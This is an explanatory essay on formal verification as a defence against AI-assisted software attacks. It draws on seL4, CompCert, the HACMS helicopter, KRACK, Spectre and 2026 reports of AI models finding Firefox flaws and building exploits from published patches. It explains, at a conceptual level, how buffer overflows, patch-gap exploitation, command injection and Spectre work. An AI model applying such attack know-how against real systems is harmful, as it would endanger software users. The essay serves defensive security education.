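# Formal verification as a defence against AI-enabled attacks, and its limits for neural networks

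## What does it mean to prove that software is secure?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must or must not do. The field dates from the late 1960s, but for decades writing proofs took so much labour that people verified only a few critical programs, including compilers, cryptographic libraries and the operating-system kernel seL4. The field is now topical because AI systems can find software flaws quickly and can also write programs together with proofs that rule out such flaws.

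Bojanova (2023), in *Bug, Fault, Error, Weakness, or Vulnerability*, defines a software security bug as a defect in code or in a specification, and a vulnerability as a chain of errors that starts from a bug and ends in an error an attacker can use. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Her example is Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. The code did not check the length given in a message, so a copy operation read past the end of the data and exposed adjacent memory. Fixing the bug removes the vulnerability, while repairing a later error in the chain only makes it less severe.

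The buffer overflow, a close relative of Heartbleed, is a good worked example. A routine copies n bytes into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) of length m. If n is larger than m, the copy overwrites whatever lies beyond the buffer. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates this "classic buffer overflow" with a program that reserves 20 characters for a last name but accepts input of any length, so a 24-character name overflows. Overflows generally crash the program, and an attacker can often choose the extra bytes so that the machine runs the attacker's own code.

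### From testing to proof

Testers usually look for such a flaw by running the routine on a large sample of its possible inputs. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of factors, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. This led to his much-repeated remark that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A good sample may be enough for everyday reliability, since users tend to send the sort of input that testers try, but an attacker will look for the input that the sample missed. Dijkstra proposed arguing from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

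Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave that kind of argument a notation in 1969. He wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P holds before program Q runs, then R holds when Q finishes. P is the precondition, R the result or postcondition. For the copy routine, with *src* for the source and *dst* for the buffer of length m, the specification and the code look like this:

```
requires  n ≤ m
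requires  n ≤ length of src
requires  src and dst do not overlap
ensures   dst[k] = src[k] for every k with 0 ≤ k < n

i := 0
while i < n
    invariant  0 ≤ i ≤ n
    invariant  dst[k] = src[k] for every k with 0 ≤ k < i
    dst[i] := src[i]
    i := i + 1
```

A loop may run any number of times, so nobody can check its passes one by one. A proof instead uses a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Here, the invariant is that the first i bytes have arrived and i is no greater than n.

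At the start, i is 0 and no bytes have been copied, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds and the loop runs again. Then i < n, and because n ≤ m, also i < m, so the write to dst[i] lands inside the buffer. After the write, byte i also matches its source, and i + 1 is at most n, so the invariant still holds. When the loop stops, i < n is false, and since i ≤ n, i must equal n. The invariant with i = n is the result we needed to prove. The argument doesn't depend on particular values of n or m, or on what the bytes are, so overflow is impossible for every input that the precondition allows.

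The condition n ≤ length of *src* rules out reading past the end of *src*, which was the Heartbleed error. The condition about overlap is easier to miss. In C, two names can refer to overlapping stretches of memory. If *dst* starts one byte before *src*, the second write overwrites src[0], and the first copied byte no longer matches its source. In 2008, a user of Frama-C, a verification tool for C, had this problem when the tool failed to verify the loop invariant of his array copy. Someone replied on the project's mailing list that the proof succeeds at once if the two arrays lie in separate regions of memory.

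If n ≤ m is a precondition, any code that calls the routine must prove that it holds. When n comes from a network message, the proof requires the program to compare n with m first. A program that lacks this comparison fails verification, so the programmer learns of the omission before the program runs.

### Four kinds of property

The routine could instead compare dst[i] with src[i] and write only when they differ. This one-line change would leave the result the same and the proof much the same. But writes take time, so someone who measures how long the copy takes learns something about how many bytes already matched, which is a leak if the bytes are a secret key. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only the contents of memory when the routine finishes, not the running time.

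Ruling out the leak requires a different theorem, one that models what the attacker can observe. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the usual choice, the constant-time policy. This policy assumes that the attacker learns the condition of every branch and the address of every memory access, so it forbids both from depending on a secret. The original loop satisfies the policy if only the bytes are secret, but not if n is secret too, because the test i < n reveals when the loop stops. Serious projects sometimes prove that code is correct without proving that it doesn't leak. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) proves that cryptographic code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, computes what the standards require. It does not prove resistance to timing leaks, although the code follows the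 constant-time style.

"Secure" always means secure with respect to some stated property. The least demanding is memory safety, which means the program never reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to it. Functional correctness also requires it to compute the right result. A copy routine that copies nothing is memory-safe but not functionally correct. The official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the example of an absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. A function that always returns 0 satisfies that postcondition. If a specification is too weak, a verifier can correctly prove that a program meets it even though the program doesn't do what its developers intended.

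Non-interference means that no secret affects what an outsider sees. The constant-time policy is a version of it in which the outsider also sees branches and memory addresses. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs, so a proof must show that any two runs with the same public data but different secrets look the same from outside. Barthe therefore classes non-interference as a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs. The standard technique, due to Goguen and Meseguer, reduces the comparison to single steps. Two states are equivalent if the outsider cannot tell them apart. The proof shows that one step from equivalent states leads to equivalent states, and that steps the outsider cannot see preserve the equivalence. The claim for whole runs follows by induction.

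Liveness means that something eventually happens, such as a request getting an answer or a loop ending. Hoare pointed out that his rules do not prove it. Without the line i := i + 1, the copy loop runs forever for any n above 0, yet its invariant holds on every pass and P {Q} R remains true, because R only has to hold if the program finishes. Dafny proves that a loop ends by requiring a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot fall below zero, here n − i. This matters for security because an attacker who can send a server into an endless loop can take it out of service.

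### Who does the proving, and what remains to trust

A machine cannot do all this in every case. As *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Checking a finished proof is far easier, and two styles of tool have developed around that difference.

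In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI model states a theorem and constructs its proof, mostly through commands called tactics that break the current goal into simpler ones. A small program inside the assistant, called the proof checker or kernel, accepts or rejects every step. Ho and colleagues give a short example, a function that computes the remainder of a number modulo the prime 3329 by multiplying, shifting and subtracting. Their theorem states that, for every input below twice the prime, the function returns the right remainder and never fails with an arithmetic overflow. The proof takes a few tactics, which unfold the definition, step through the lines and leave the remaining arithmetic to an automatic procedure.

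An automated verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, shifts most of that work to a logic solver. The programmer writes the code with its preconditions, postconditions and invariants, which for the copy routine would be little more than the block above. The solver then tries to complete the proof. If it fails, the programmer has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver was unable to prove correct code, which can be difficult, according to the Dafny guide.

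*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from the developers of Lean, argues this point forcefully, objecting that such solvers return only a pass or fail and that proofs often break when the solver changes or someone rewords a specification without altering its meaning. Lean's developers are not neutral, and an automated verifier is plainly less work for a routine the size of the copy loop. But Ho and colleagues, who also chose Lean, likewise count unpredictable automation among the reasons why verifying low-level code has taken so much more effort than writing it.

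The two styles also differ in what the user must trust. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold. A kernel of a few thousand lines is small enough for a person to audit, but users of an automated verifier must ordinarily trust its solver, which is a much larger program. Both styles also require trust in other components. Hoare already noted that his proofs depended on the compiler and the hardware. Ho and colleagues trust the Rust compiler, the two programs that translate Rust into Lean, the Lean kernel, their descriptions of certain processor instructions, and the formal version of each cryptographic standard. They do not have to trust the proofs, because the kernel checks them, so they can leave most of the proof-writing to AI agents.

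A proof can remove items from the list of things that must be trusted. *Granite* (2026) describes a proof about a processor design that covers leakage. The proof removes the need to trust the circuit, but it relies on the Rocq kernel and on a description, about 700 lines long, of what the instructions do and what they reveal. Compilers are an awkward item on the list because, as Barthe points out, the usual notion of a correct compiler does not preserve security properties. A compiler can keep every result right and still turn constant-time source code into machine code that leaks.

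The specification always remains part of the trusted base, because it can only be checked against what people intended. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a system that takes its specifications from existing test programs for software libraries. The resulting proof covers the calls that the test program makes and no other use of the library. Ho and colleagues guard against a wrong specification by writing it line by line alongside the published standard, testing it on the official test data, and proving facts that should follow from it, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

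### Building the flaw out

Software is secure by construction when the way it is made rules out a whole class of flaws, so nobody has to find them afterwards. The easiest way to achieve this is to use a memory-safe language. Java, for example, checks every array access as the program runs, so a copy that is too long for its destination stops with an error at the first byte past the end. That may still help an attacker who only wants to stop the program. MITRE also notes that some languages let the programmer switch the protection off, and that calling code written in another language can bring the overflow back. Types, the labels by which a language sorts its data, can exclude other mistakes. *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (Khachaturov, 2026) gives the example of a network connection. If a programmer represents it by two yes-or-no flags, "connected" and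 "connecting", both can be true at once, which makes no sense. Replacing the flags with a single three-valued state makes that combination impossible to express.

Writing code together with a proof gives a stronger guarantee than checking it as it runs. Dafny proves before the program runs that every array access is within bounds, so the program needs no bounds checks and cannot stop because one fails.

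Programmers can also use a generator to produce the low-level code from a formal description. Nobody then writes the copy loop by hand or forgets to compare n with m, but the generator becomes part of the trusted base unless it or its output is proved correct. Fiat-Crypto and Vale, two toolchains for verified cryptography, are generators in this broad sense. Ho and colleagues report that engineers resist generated code because they fear they won't be able to maintain it, and their own project verifies code as programmers wrote it.

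All of these methods work on symbolic components, the parts of a system made of explicit rules or code that one can reason about step by step. The copy loop has a usable invariant because someone designed the loop for a purpose and every line contributes to it. A neural component gets its behaviour from numerical weights learned from data. Anyone who has the weights can read them all and repeat the arithmetic, but no line of it corresponds to n ≤ m. Most of what people want from a neural component, such as recognising a pedestrian, also has no formal specification that a proof could address.

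## Why do AI-enabled attacks strengthen the case for proof?

Developers of large programs have mostly not tried to remove every flaw. In an April 2026 post, *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox developer Mozilla wrote that the industry had instead aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. This works only while finding a flaw and building an attack on it are expensive, and AI is reducing both costs. Defenders also have the harder task, because they have to close every usable flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

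Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* concludes that defenders will lose any race to find bugs, so they should prove critical components correct instead. Galois is a formal-methods firm, so it would benefit if people agreed, but university researchers reached a similar view a year earlier.

### Why attackers may gain first

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) surveyed what AI systems had done at each stage of attack and defence, and predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They note that most of the relevant abilities serve both sides. A tool that finds flaws for a developer also finds them for an attacker, and a tool that diagnoses crashes can also help build exploits. Their prediction therefore rests on differences in how attackers and defenders can use the same tools.

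AI mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can try again or pick another target, but a faulty AI-written patch may break a working system, and a single missed attack can undo the whole defence. Attackers can therefore use unreliable AI sooner. Defenders also act more slowly on what they find, because they have to test each patch, resolve conflicts with other software and distribute the result. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for this process in hospital systems. As attacks become cheaper and more frequent, defence becomes more expensive, so organisations with little money may give up some protections.

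One hypothesis is that, because AI output is partly random, an attacker and a defender using AI to search the same program might find different flaws. The defender would then be fixing one set while the attacker exploited another.

They think the balance could shift toward defenders in the long run. Defenders could get access to new models before the public does, and AI could write and check patches. AI-assisted verification and secure-by-design development could also leave attackers with few flaws to find. This forecast has no date, is not based on measurements, and depends on defenders doing the work.

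### What AI systems find now

That survey's evidence on capability is out of date. The best models it covered scored about 30% on a benchmark of vulnerable code, using a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and rarely solved expert-level hacking challenges.

Results from 2026 are much stronger. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects while testing its model Claude Opus 4.6, and sent Mozilla 112 reports within two weeks. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* counts 22 security vulnerabilities among them, 14 of high severity, and 90 other bugs. People had searched Firefox's code by hand and with automated tools for more than two decades.

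A few weeks later Mozilla tried a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. It fixed 423 security bugs in all of April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Two of the bugs it described publicly were 15 and 20 years old.

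A high-severity bug in Firefox may not be enough for an attack. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. Firefox also runs the code that displays a web page in a sandbox, a compartment with few privileges, so an attacker normally needs one flaw to take over the sandbox and another to get out of it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested GLM 5.3, a Z.ai model whose weights anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. Once a user loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an account on the Russian site iXBT, each attack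 took 12 to 48 hours to develop. Every attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time and used to escape the browser's sandbox. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 had been spent, so the price of an attack has not fallen uniformly, even between these two browsers.

Real attackers use such systems too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on what verification could realistically secure, mentions an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group probably ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

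### Why finding 95% of the flaws may not be enough

A small model makes the asymmetry concrete. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability 0.95, and the attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.5, independently of the defender. For any given flaw, the probability that the defender misses it and the attacker finds it is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The probability that this happens for none of the 100 flaws is

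```
(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^100  =  0.975^100  ≈  0.08
```

So the defender removes 95 flaws on average, but the attacker still finds at least one of those that remain 92% of the time. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the model | Chance that the attacker cannot attack |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.1 | 61% |
| Defender finds each flaw with probability 0.99 | 61% |
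| Program has 1,000 flaws | practically zero |
| Attacker needs one flaw from each of two groups of 50 | 48% |
| Proof excludes 70 of the 100 flaws | 47% |

The second row shows that if AI raises the attacker's success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 and the defender doesn't improve, the program goes from probably safe to almost certainly vulnerable. The defender can compensate by searching better, but would have to find about 99.98% of the flaws for a 99% chance that the attacker finds nothing. The row with two groups crudely models the Firefox sandbox, and it shows that layered defences help a lot even when each layer has flaws.

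A proof that excludes a whole class of flaws leaves none of them for anyone to find, so a better attacking model doesn't help the attacker there. The 70 excluded flaws in the last row stand for memory errors such as buffer overflows, which cause 70% of security vulnerabilities according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. That share must vary with the programming language. Even without those 70, the other 30 flaws give the attacker a better than even chance of success. The calculation also assumes that the proof's assumptions hold, and attackers have sometimes got around them.

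### What if the defender searches first?

The weak point of this model is its assumption that the attacker and defender search independently. If both run the same AI model on the same code, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, the defender finds every flaw the attacker would have found, so the attacker finds none of the five that remain.

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Bobby Holley makes the optimistic case that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". When a bug takes a skilled person months to find, the attacker has the advantage, because finding one such bug is worth the effort and no defender can find them all that way. That advantage disappears if a machine can find all of them with little effort. Holley writes that Mozilla had seen no type of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't.

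For the defender to have a 90% chance of being safe in the model above, the overlap would have to be large enough to cut the attacker's chance of finding a given flaw that the defender missed from 50% to about 2%. That is possible if the attacker has the same AI model as the defender and no more computing power or ingenuity. It is much less likely if the attacker has a better or different AI model.

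The closest thing to a test is Mozilla's experience with Firefox, which suggests that a defender who has searched for bugs with one AI model isn't safe from the next. Mozilla had already found many vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 when it switched to the stronger Mythos Preview, which found 271 more. The stronger model may not explain all of the new finds, because Mozilla had also improved the software around the model and searched more of the browser. Searching early did help, since Mozilla fixed those 271 bugs and attackers using Mythos Preview can no longer find them. But in May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet run out of bugs to find.

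Outsiders were still finding dozens of vulnerabilities in Firefox after Mozilla had spent more than half a year searching with AI. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* breaks down the 167 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026. Mozilla's own staff reported 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. All 41 from OpenAI were of high severity. The total isn't comparable with earlier releases, because Mozilla now gives a separate entry to each memory bug its staff find. Some of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported may be in newly written code, and Mozilla might have found others itself a little later.

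In Epoch AI's test, GLM 5.3 found the unpublished flaw in every attack. Repeated searches by one model are therefore clearly not independent, and a defender who had set GLM 5.3 the same task first would probably have found the flaw too. Yet Mozilla had been running frontier models over Firefox for months and didn't know about it. I think searching first removes a large part of what an attacker would find, but the defender has to keep repeating the search with every capable model an attacker might use. Mozilla needed more than 100 people to contribute code to the spring effort, and a library with two volunteer maintainers can't match that.

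### The time between a fix and its installation

Finding a flaw before attackers do only helps users once they have the fix. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and during this delay, known as the patch gap, an attacker can read the fix and work out what was wrong. Skilled people have always been able to do this, but Epoch AI's test showed that a freely available model can do it cheaply.

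In KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), researchers gave GLM 5.3 a Firefox version, simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day, and told it to look for fixes that the release did not yet contain. Mozilla labels security fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw, but the model picked out the security fixes and chose which flaws to combine without further help. It succeeded against every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, so even users who installed each update on the day it came out were exposed.

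Shorter gaps would help, but Firefox had already moved to a faster release cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Mozilla has since announced plans to stagger some fixes, so that fixes for the sandbox and for the code inside it are less often visible at the same time (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). An attacker who works out one flaw from its fix would then have fewer clues to the other. Mozilla also keeps some tests private until users have the update, since a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. These measures should make attacks harder, though nobody has yet published a repeat of the experiment with them in place.

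The patch gap is a serious problem for the optimistic case, because each published fix gives attackers a hint about the flaw, and most software updates reach users far more slowly than Firefox's do. Proof has an advantage over search here, since code that never contained the flaw needs no fix and gives no hint. But this advantage applies mainly to new software. A verified replacement for an old component is itself an update, and a hospital that takes 471 days to install a patch won't install the replacement any sooner.

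No one can currently prove a whole browser correct. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* rules browsers out because of their size, so their developers will have to keep finding and patching flaws. Developers can still exclude some classes of flaw by using a memory-safe language. Of the 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159, 97 were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A memory-safe language prevents these errors without a separate proof for each program.

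Sometimes a change of design is enough to stop a kind of attack. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser so that nothing could alter them, instead of fixing each case. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI search, they found that the models had tried to escape this way many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped them.

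## Has proved software withstood attack, and where has it broken?

The best evidence of how well proved software holds up comes from work on an operating-system kernel, a compiler and a helicopter, all done before AI models could write proofs.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps all other programs apart. A flaw in the kernel can expose everything that runs on it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved the kernel's C code functionally correct with the proof assistant Isabelle.

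They wrote an abstract specification of what each system call (a request from a program to the kernel) must do, and a more detailed one with the data structures and algorithms. Then they wrote the C code by hand. They proved refinement, meaning that the abstract specification allows everything the C code can do. To do this, they defined a relation between the states of the program and the states of the specification, and showed that whenever the program takes a step from a related state, the specification permits a step that leads to a related state. If this holds for every step, the specification allows every run of the program.

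This model represents programs running on the kernel as arbitrary changes to any memory they are allowed to write, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. As long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and no program can overflow a kernel buffer with a crafted system call.

The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel of this kind would take about six person-years. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the other 1,200, which run only at start-up, and 600 lines of assembly code, and it assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct.

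Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or changes someone forgot to carry over, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. A kernel with thousands of users would have had more of its defects fixed before the proof started, so the nine-to-one ratio probably overstates the advantage of proof somewhat.

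In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended their earlier proof to show that the kernel's binary code does what the C code says, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules.

### The CompCert compiler

A correct C program can still behave incorrectly if the compiler translates it wrongly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. These programs don't depend on any result that the C standard leaves open, so each has exactly one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more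 than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the eleven was CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq that took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's front end, which had no proof. In one of them, CompCert mistranslated the comparison −1 <= (1 && x). The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the compiled program returned false. Two other bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on an instruction field. CompCert put larger numbers there, and the next tool in the chain rejected them.

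Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. CompCert's developer then extended the proof to part of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent testing the new version revealed no mistranslations. Csmith mainly targets the optimising stages, so this is strong evidence about the part of CompCert that had a proof. The tests provide little evidence about features that Csmith's programs did not use at the time, such as floating-point arithmetic.

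Even a compiler without bugs can remove a security check. Yang and colleagues mention Google's Native Client, a sandbox for running untrusted code, where a routine rewrite introduced an operation whose result the C standard doesn't define. The standard allows a compiler to translate such an operation in any way, and the compiled program no longer contained the sandbox's safety check. A proof about C code must show that the code never performs such operations, as the seL4 proof does.

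### The helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested proved software against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter from Boeing. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, reports that in 2013 a red team of professional attackers hired by DARPA gained enough control of the helicopter's original version to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

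The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the motors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large application on Linux, so an attacker who broke into any part of it had access to everything on that computer. Boeing's engineers put the application in a virtual machine on top of seL4, then split it into several parts that could exchange only a few kinds of message, and finally rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine because replacing it was not worthwhile. The designers expected an attacker to get into that virtual machine. From there the attacker could send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives, but could not reach the encryption keys or send commands to the flight computer.

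DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The blue team, which had rebuilt it, then gave the red team full administrator rights on the camera's virtual machine and all the code and documentation, but the red team could not break out of the virtual machine. In February 2017 the red team repeated the attack while the helicopter was flying with people on board, and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance also attacked the mission computer. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course.

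DARPA writes that the proofs "mathematically guaranteed" this outcome, a stronger claim than seL4's developers make. They had theorems about the kernel and the code that connects components, but none about the helicopter as a whole. They argued only informally that its architecture made it secure, and their proof about the start-up program covered a model of the program, not its code. Much of the software had no proof of correctness. The authentication and mission software was written in Ivory, a language that excludes memory errors, and the network software was written in ordinary C.

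The trial therefore supports a narrower but still important conclusion, that a small proved kernel can confine a break-in to the unproved program where it happened, even if the attacker has full control of that program. One human team's failure over six weeks is weak evidence of how a team with today's AI models would do. The theorem about the kernel is better evidence, because it covers every possible system call, whether a person or an AI devises it.

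### Attacks that nobody listed

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* makes the standard argument that a specification only has to state what the program should do, so its writer does not have to foresee every attack. A list of forbidden attacks would always be out of date, because attackers have invented new ways to take over programs for decades.

Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and a proof shows that it always returns the correct sum. If an attacker could make it run their own code, perhaps by a trick that nobody has yet invented, they could make it return zero. Zero is never the sum of positive numbers, so the proof rules out any such trick, even though the specification doesn't mention buffer overflows or injected code. Proving only that the service always returns a positive number would also rule it out. The same argument works for almost any specification,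 because almost all of them forbid something that an attacker could do by running arbitrary code.

Preventing attacks that stop short of a takeover requires a stronger specification, because any behaviour the specification leaves open is also open to an attacker. For example, a bug might add one byte of a secret key to every sum. A specification that requires the correct sum rules this out. If the specification requires only a positive result, the bug is allowed, and an attacker can subtract the true sum to recover the byte.

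A refinement proof does not rule out leaks of secrets. If the specification permits several results, a program can choose among them according to a secret and still refine the specification. seL4's developers therefore had to prove confidentiality separately, as a non-interference property. Timing leaks also need a separate specification, as they did for the copy routine.

Klein and colleagues conceded that a proof of this sort only guarantees that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but noted that their specification was a third as long as the C code and much simpler to reason about. The argument also depends on the attacker's input reaching only proved code and on the machine behaving as the proof's model describes, but each of these assumptions has failed in practice.

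### A step missing from the model: KRACK

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved on paper that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack called KRACK that worked against nearly every device that used the handshake correctly.

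The phone installs the key after the third message and starts encrypting. It gives each packet a number, and it must never use the same number twice with the same key. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet numbers. An attacker positioned between the two can cause this just by blocking the fourth message.

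The phone now encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used. In the usual WPA2 cipher, the key and the packet number determine a stream of bytes, which the phone XORs with the message. Two packets with the same key and number therefore share a stream, and an attacker who can guess the contents of one can work out the stream and read the other. Some versions of Android and Linux were even easier to attack because they erased the key from memory after its first use and so installed a key of all zeros.

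The attacker never learns the negotiated key or impersonates either side in the handshake, so both proved properties still hold during the attack. The proof's model did not include when a device installs the key, so it could not be used to prove that this happens only once. Vendors fixed the problem by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. The proof covered the protocol's design rather than any code, and it was not machine-checked. Machine checking would not have helped, because the theorem did not cover key installation.

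### Bugs at the boundary of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three proved systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three copy data across several servers so that the service can survive if one fails. IronFleet's developers used Dafny for their proofs, and the developers of Verdi and Chapar used Rocq. The researchers found 16 bugs across the three systems.

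| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that connects proved code to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are remarkable because protocols of this kind are hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. The connecting layer made up only a few hundred lines of each system but contained eleven bugs, most of the total, and nine of them could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no bugs in that layer.

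One of Verdi's bugs was a command injection flaw, a very familiar type of security flaw. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it didn't check whether a client had put a line break inside the name of an item. A client could hide a second command there, and the server would carry out both. It then sent two replies where the client expected one, so every later request got the reply to a different request. The proved protocol correctly copied the injected command to all the servers. The argument about unlisted attacks doesn't apply here because the input passed through unproved code first.

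Another bug was in code that Verdi's developers had proved correct. A function that lists missing entries called itself once for each entry, and when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory for its pending calls and crashed. The theorem covered what the function returns and assumed unlimited memory.

Fonseca and colleagues showed that IronFleet's specification was incomplete. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so the server has code to ensure that it carries out each request only once. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and understood that the property they had proved did not include this guarantee. Their original code worked correctly, but a later change could have broken it without invalidating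 the proof. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could also make IronFleet's framework accept incorrect programs.

These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are a small sample. Still, Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the boundary, the specification and the tools, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. So a team that has proved its core can spend its testing time on the small amount of code around it.

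### Hardware that does more than the model: Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. The attacks exploit processor behaviour missing from nearly all the hardware descriptions that software proofs rely on.

To save time, a processor guesses which way a branch in the program will go and starts executing the instructions on that path. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can exploit this when a program checks that i is less than m before reading entry i of an array, and then uses the value it read to choose a place in a second table. The attacker first supplies many valid values of i, so that the processor guesses that the check will succeed, and then supplies one far beyond the end of the array.

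The processor runs ahead and reads a secret byte from beyond the array, then reads the table entry that corresponds to that byte. It soon detects the error and discards both results, but the table entry remains in the cache, so it is quicker to read than the others. The attacker times a read of each entry to learn the secret byte.

A proof that this program never reads outside the array remains correct, because the second read never happens in the proof's model. Every theorem about functional correctness remains true under Spectre for the same reason, so none of them protects against it. seL4's developers say that their confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks and that these need other measures. Proving that such leaks are absent requires a description of the processor that includes what it reveals by running ahead, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to write one.

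### Verified libraries in 2026

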